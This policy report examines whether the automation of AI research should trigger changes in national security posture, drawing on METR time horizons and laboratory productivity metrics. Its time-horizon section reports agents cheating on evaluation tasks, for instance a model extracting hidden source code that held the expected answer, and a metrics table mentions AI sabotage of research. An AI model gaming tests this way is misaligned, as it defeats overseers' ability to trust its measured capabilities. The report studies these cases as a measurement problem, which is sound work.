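# Automation of AI research as a trigger for changing national security posture

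## What it means to tie security policy to the automation of AI research

AI research automation means AI systems doing work in AI research and development that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. The leading AI companies already rely on it, and they use it more as their models improve. Governments and analysts now ask whether its progress should change a state's posture. A state's posture is its standing position on a security matter, including its alert level, the powers it is using and its policy toward rivals. A government that ties its posture to AI research automation decides in advance what evidence from AI laboratories would make it change its posture, and what it would then do.

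METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published evidence of this kind on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given METR access to internal data. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they thought AI itself accounted for much of the speed-up. No government rule specified how to respond to such a finding. In the United States, the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

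Anthropic had its own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company can respond to a crossed threshold with safeguards or a delay, but only a government can put a military command on alert or negotiate with Beijing, and it would have to make those decisions with whatever evidence reached it.

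### Good's argument, and what it leaves open

This worry goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, quotes the line that made the argument famous, that such a machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", and its proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

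Even if a machine better than every human designer could build a better machine than they could, the argument doesn't show how much better each generation will be, and the explosion depends on that. If the first successor is 10 percent more capable, the next 5 percent more, and every later gain is half the one before, improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If every generation is instead 10 percent more capable than the last, capability grows almost elevenfold after 25 generations, and in less time if better machines also finish their design work faster. Logic alone can't settle which case is closer to reality, because that depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and how far chips, data and slow experiments hold research back.

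Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with little or no human direction. People disagree about whether it has begun, partly because they define it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined it in a September 2026 essay as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and by that definition it is well under way. Scribner, writing the same month, reserved the term for models that build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and concluded that this was not yet happening. Critics in Scribner's account saw the milestone as little more than the automation of coding. If a law or treaty used the term without defining it, readers would disagree about whether it already applied.

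Automation, by contrast, comes in degrees. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research. This includes tools that make researchers faster without taking over any part of their job. Partial automation may matter a good deal for security. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's reasoning missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A government that waited for full automation could find that much of the change had already happened.

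Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. It could last months or decades, or progress could stall before AI gets that far. CSET reports no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau, even if companies keep handing more of their research to AI.

### Why single out this sign

Advanced AI could threaten a state in many ways, such as through cyberattacks or new weapons, and each danger has its own warning signs. Automating AI research affects how soon all of these dangers arrive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a reply to METR that acceleration matters because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

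In a hypothetical case, a government needs three years to replace the software that protects its power grid, and at the current pace of progress, AI will be able to break that software in six years. The government therefore has three years to spare. If AI progress then doubles in speed, AI will be able to break the software in three years and the government will have no time to spare, even though nobody has learned anything new about power grids or hacking.

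Faster research also leaves less time to make decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

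The problem Forethought describes comes from uneven speed. Technology accelerates, while human thought and the schedules of parliaments and ministries mostly don't. If everything sped up together, the same history would just happen faster. Forethought also illustrates the problem by imagining that technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

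This argument has limits, some of which Forethought concedes. AI advisers might help leaders decide faster and better. The speed-up would also vary by field, with large gains in mathematics and computer science and smaller ones where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments. So a surge in AI research is more informative about software-borne dangers, such as cyberattack, than about weapons that still need to be built and tested. It is a reason for governments to re-examine every timetable, but not to shorten them all by the same factor.

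### Acting now, watching, changing course

Planners in other fields have worked out a method for preparing for changes whose timing nobody could predict. They immediately do whatever cannot wait. They then choose signposts, which are observable quantities or events that show which future is arriving. Finally, they set triggers, which are signpost values at which they make, or formally consider, a stated change of policy.

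Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out one version, which the research organisation RAND had developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Until then, national security planners had mostly extrapolated current trends into a single most likely future. The Soviet collapse showed how badly that could fail. Assumption-based planning begins instead with what an organisation can know, the beliefs that its present plans rest on, and takes five steps:

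1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the period the plan covers, and how.
3. Define signposts that would reveal an assumption weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true or, where its failure would be welcome, to bring that failure about.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

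The first step, identifying assumptions, is difficult because leaders can forget they are making them. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, points out that unwelcome surprises can often be traced to these forgotten assumptions. A likely example for AI is the belief that systems will improve about as much next year as they did this year. A government that reviews its AI policy once a year may be making this assumption without ever having written it down. An agreement to limit the speed of automated research would be a shaping action, and training a crisis staff would be a hedge.

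Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be unambiguous and genuine (not faked). They had more trouble with ambiguity. In one of their Army scenarios, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They decided that even if the UN intervened in each of the next seven conflicts, this would only corroborate the scenario, and someone would still have to judge when there was enough corroboration. "AI now writes most of the company's code" is the same sort of evidence. It fits both a world on the way to takeoff and one in which programmers have acquired a very good tool.

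The Army planners had less difficulty with technological signposts, partly because weapons reach the field a fairly predictable time after they are demonstrated. That interval may not exist for AI. Companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it, according to CSET, so the first public demonstration can come after the first important use.

Flood defence shows how triggers work when the response is slow. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) mapped out sequences of measures for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, under scenarios in which the sea rises 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. Their central concept is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which a measure no longer meets its objective. The date when a measure reaches that point, which they call its sell-by date, depends on the scenario. For the area around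 the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a dam, they estimated that the current plan would suffice for roughly 30 years and that improvements could extend that by about ten years. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea and raise its dikes to match, or hold the lake at its current level and install very large pumps. A good plan can leave that choice for later, but it has to keep both options possible and specify the conditions that would force a decision.

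The trigger must come well before the tipping point, because dikes take time to build. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch needed about half a century to complete their dams and barriers, according to ClimateChangePost. If a dike is adequate until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 20 years to build, the order to build must go out when the sea has risen 30 centimetres. If the sea then starts to rise twice as fast, the new dike will be ten years late. Automating AI research could similarly speed up AI progress.

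The analogy fails in an important way because a rival government, unlike the sea, may hide what planners need to measure and react to their preparations. No one has shown that plans of this kind work better than others. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and Haasnoot and colleagues offer their Rhine example, which makes many simplifications, only as an illustration and a first tentative test. The reason to use the method is that it makes planners write down in advance what would change their minds.

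### Three ways to change posture

States start from ordinary competition, in which companies race one another and governments promote their own firms and restrict what rivals can buy, without treating AI as an emergency. A trigger could move a state away from this in three directions.

An emergency footing mainly changes what a government does at home. The government raises its alert level and prepares or uses powers that it leaves unused in normal times, such as powers to demand information from AI companies, protect their models from theft, or take part directly in decisions about what they develop. It can do this based on secret evidence about domestic companies.

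Cooperation means working with rivals to reduce a shared danger. States might exchange warnings or agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research, usually on condition that others do the same. Secret evidence is of little use for this because rivals have to believe it too.

Coercive action means using threats, economic pressure, sabotage or armed attack to try to make another state slow or stop its AI research. The evidence for deciding whether to act is inside the rival's laboratories, where a foreign government can see least, and a mistake could start a war.

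A state may combine these three responses. It might go onto emergency footing so that others take its offer of talks seriously, or threaten coercion to get an agreement. But the same signal need not justify all three, because the consequences of being wrong differ so much between them.

### Too late or too early

An earlier trigger for changing security policy gives a government more time to respond but is more likely to be a false alarm. The best evidence of a takeoff would be a takeoff in progress, and by then a government might lack the time to decide on a response and carry it out. Earlier evidence is consistent with a wider range of futures, including those in which nothing dramatic happens. CSET calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", but warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. More data may help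 less than hoped, because experts who disagree about the future start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and the new data may not change their minds.

A false alarm may lead a government to use exceptional powers needlessly and frighten a rival into racing harder, and fewer people will believe the next warning. If METR is right that the July models may have crossed Anthropic's threshold while posing little risk of catastrophe, the threshold was not necessarily a bad one, because an early warning should come before the danger, but crossing it would have been a poor reason for sabotage.

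Dewar and colleagues suggest three questions for deciding whether to act now: how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long the response would take. The answers vary by response. Briefing officials is quick and does little harm if the alarm is false, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. A treaty may take years, which is a reason to start talks before the evidence is good. Dewar and colleagues also allow for signposts that planners begin to watch only after another has appeared, so that a first, doubtful signal can lead to closer inspection instead of mobilisation.

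Speed is still a problem. Haasnoot and colleagues accept an estimate of a tipping point's timing that is "roughly right", for example 50 years away on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. If the tipping point comes a fifth sooner than the average, planners lose a decade but still have four. If takeoff lasts a year, an error of a fifth is about ten weeks, and nobody can yet forecast takeoff nearly that precisely.

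## Reading the growth of task time horizons

A government that wants an indicator of AI research automation would probably look first at METR's time horizons, which are free to read and cover models released since 2019. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially over that period. In 2026, the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks can measure, so the newest figures are the least certain.

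### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks in its suite. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people usually attempt each task. METR has no valid timing for 29 percent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses a value set by an expert instead.

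METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. Each agent tries every task six times. An automatic scorer marks each try as a success or failure, and reviewers check suspicious tries for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

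log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task and p is the agent's chance of success, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, t = 2^(α/β).

An imaginary agent has even odds of success on a four-hour task, and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length (β is then about 0.69). Its odds are therefore 2 to 1 on a two-hour task (a 67 percent chance), 4 to 1 on a one-hour task (80 percent), and 1 to 2 on an eight-hour task (33 percent). This agent has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

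A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one four-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent repeatedly would therefore help with only some of its failures.

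### The doubling time shortens

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) first reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and noted that the trend might have accelerated. By August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

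METR revised its task suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revised doubling time was about 196 days over the whole period, close to the original figure, but only about 130 days since 2023. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and sevenfold at the faster one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, gives the current estimate since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158. That interval corresponds to between fivefold and elevenfold growth a year.

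The same data file, as it stood in October 2026, contains these estimates for recent models, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
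| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve-fitting and corrected the figure in March. For the early Mythos Preview, it reported only "at least 16 hours", because it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

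Opus 4.6 led at least one careful forecaster to raise a prediction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to exceed 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

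The choice between the 50 and 80 percent horizons can change which model looks best. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80 percent horizon. The intervals overlap, so neither ranking is certain. The 50 percent figure is more relevant when results are easy to check. A laboratory using an agent to speed up a program, for example, can discard the failed attempts and keep the versions that run faster. The 80 percent figure is a better guide to work that nobody will review, although even 80 percent is low for a long chain of steps. As Metavert points out, 20 steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time will all succeed only 36 percent of the time.

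METR says that the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar, so either would do for tracking growth. Whoever sets a trigger would still have to specify which one it uses, because the 50 percent horizon is four to ten times the 80 percent horizon for the models in the table.

### Running out of long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Once an agent can do most of the longest tasks, its results still rule out a short time horizon but can hardly rule out a very long one. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon extends from a little under half the estimate to five times the estimate. The human completion times for long tasks are also more often guesses.

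Cheating makes matters worse. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs illegitimate. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated its 50 percent horizon in three ways:

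- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- 71 hours without the runs that involved cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Under its standard rule, which gives the lowest number, METR assumes that an agent that cheated could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows how often that is true. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied mainly on other benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and the long-term trend, rather than the horizon, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

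In August, METR's page listed other recent models that had no estimate, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. METR has limited capacity, needs at least a week or two for each evaluation, and publishes only estimates it is confident in. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. A gap in the chart could therefore appear because progress had slowed or because the test had stopped working.

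The fitted trend can also miss a recent change of pace. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with a 50 percent horizon above 16 hours. The rule excludes unreliable numbers, but it also removes the models most likely to reveal such a change.

METR has since tried to extend its range. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

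Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem, because length means something different for large projects. A person who spends an hour on a single software bug has to keep all of it in mind. A project that takes one person several months, Cotra argues, is often a set of shorter tasks that a team could divide up. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months, but thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects. Increasing the time horizon from 80 to 160 hours could then matter much less than the earlier increase from 40 to 80.

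### Which parts of the trend hold up

In outside reanalyses of METR's public data, the doubling time has held up better than the individual horizons. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

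The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian instead question METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced it with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the fast growth since then came in the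 range where extra length adds little difficulty, and is less impressive than growth at the same rate above 30 minutes.

The January revision was also only a partly independent check. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 170 tasks in METR's first public data release and 228 in its second, with 155 in common, so a flaw in the shared tasks would affect both releases.

### Tidy tasks and real jobs

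METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that are harder to judge. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone already familiar with a project. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically.

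The time horizon may understate what agents can do on tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgement. One likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and is easiest to apply when success can be checked automatically.

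AI research needs both work whose results a computer can measure, such as making training code run faster, and work that is harder to judge, such as choosing a research direction. A poor choice of direction may not become obvious for months. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had still improved on such tasks, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees.

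Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap by comparing METR-style horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He extrapolates the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. For the same models at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work was about 12 minutes.

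The size of that gap depends partly on the extrapolation. The longest 80 percent horizon in METR's data file, 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview, is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, though the comparison involves different models. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If more than one task in five were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80 percent horizon. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, so a government should not read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of a researcher's job. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, so the growth rate may carry over better than the level.

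### Time horizons as a signpost

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a government had set a trigger at a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was below 16 hours and the one for the early Mythos Preview was above it, but the intervals around both included it. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed the trigger would have depended on how METR scored cheating. A precise number on this scale is therefore no longer the unambiguous signpost that Dewar and colleagues wanted.

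The chart also lags behind the companies' best models because it covers only public ones. When the best public model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, METR judged that the best internal models were probably already at 16 hours or more.

Even a perfect measurement of capability would not show that AI research was speeding up. The doubling time could shorten because companies bought more chips, found a training method that suited METR's kind of task, or had AI helping their researchers, and the time-horizon chart would look the same in each case. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic came from a separate study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as about 1.3 to 3.

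That estimate is closer to what a government needs to know, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By contrast, anyone can download the time-horizon data and recalculate the trend, including a rival government that distrusts both METR and the United States. Time horizons are therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for reaching a conclusion. If the next set of long tasks shows the doubling time falling well below 129 days, officials would have good reason to ask the companies for their internal records, but not yet to assume that AI caused the acceleration.

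## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

Reports from inside AI laboratories about how much AI contributes to their research often mix up three quantities. The degree of automation is the share of the work that AI does. Uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in an earlier reference period. A laboratory could have AI do 90 percent of its coding and its researchers could work twice as fast, but its models might still improve only 1.3 times as fast because researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments.

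Governments have most reason to care about acceleration, but companies mostly publish figures on automation, which are much easier to collect.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, drew up a list of fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track:

| Kind | Metrics | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on AI research tasks; those scores compared with people's and with those of people using AI; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given performance | Write more tests of safety research and of work other than software engineering |
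| Survey | Researchers' estimates of their own productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Design standard questions and ask them regularly |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Build tracking tools and agree on what counts as an incident |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how computing is divided among activities; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Classify computing use and collect permissions across teams |

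Chan and colleagues don't think any one of these measures is enough, and several concern how well people can oversee automated research rather than how fast it goes. The list doesn't include the share of code written by AI, which is the number companies quote most often.

### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) has the best-known figures. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

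The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to do it, so the fixes should not be counted as four years of labour saved.

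Thomas Kwa of METR still thinks the figure is informative. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies an uplift of more than a factor of two for individual researchers. The value of the extra code depends on whether it can make up for less of the other inputs to research.

Suppose coding used to take a third of a researcher's time. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, making coding eight times faster cuts the time per project from 1 to 2/3 + 1/24, or about 0.71. The uplift is about 1.4, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.5. If researchers can switch to projects that use more code, output is often modeled as proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^(1/3) = 2.

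Under fixed proportions, though, the researcher would produce only 1.4 times as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff have moved towards code-heavy work, or that the code has grown longer without doing more.

The fixed-proportions case is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

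### Asking the researchers

In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would with no AI. The question covered only projects that respondents would have been working on anyway, which should have excluded work they took on only because AI was available. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition of uplift.

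Outside reviewers have been harsher about such polls. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that respondents to similar surveys had been badly calibrated.

In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning the difference AI makes to how long tasks take, and value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day gains a lot of speed on that task, but little value if the chart was hardly worth making. Comparing task times can also understate the gain in value, because it leaves out more valuable work that people attempt only because they have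 AI.

Productivity gains from AI can also be estimated from records of how people used their agents, rather than from their opinions. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff. METR presents the method as a way to find an upper bound on the productivity gain, so it can rule out a very large gain but can't show that there is a substantial one.

### Handing over whole tasks

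Counting finished tasks comes closer to measuring research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as much as its measures of agent use, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

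A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed that the intern's performance was uneven. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) also noted this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

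The 46 percent is roughly what one would expect from agents with a 50 percent time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own work. METR estimated a much longer horizon, 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier, on its test tasks. The difference fits the gap Naam found between tests and real jobs. The trend may also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers choose which work to give them and may hand over harder tasks as their trust grows.

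Anthropic reported that Claude Code had a success rate of 76 percent on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model decides whether a session succeeded, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rate in the short term. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

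Agents are strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

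In another experiment, Anthropic left more to the agents, asking them how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. A score of zero meant performing only as well as the weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

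Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second Claude, acting as a judge that could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51 percent. In a check on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So the models improved at spotting mistakes, but a laboratory that always let them overrule its researchers would still discard many good decisions.

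Automatic scoring can also overstate agents' abilities. METR found that, of the solutions from recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

### Trials with a comparison group

None of these figures shows what the same people would have achieved without AI. A randomised trial can estimate this. In the best-known one, METR (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

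The developers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with much better tools and a different kind of work, but it shows how far off sincere estimates can be.

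The trial is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness because it tested the tools of early 2025, before most of the growth in agents' abilities. In newer data that METR (2026) reported in February, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, if it might mean working without AI. This makes a fair comparison group harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

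One way to measure uplift without asking participants to give up AI is to compare two AI models. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 in a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. This design measures how much a newer model adds to an older one, but it doesn't measure the total uplift from AI.

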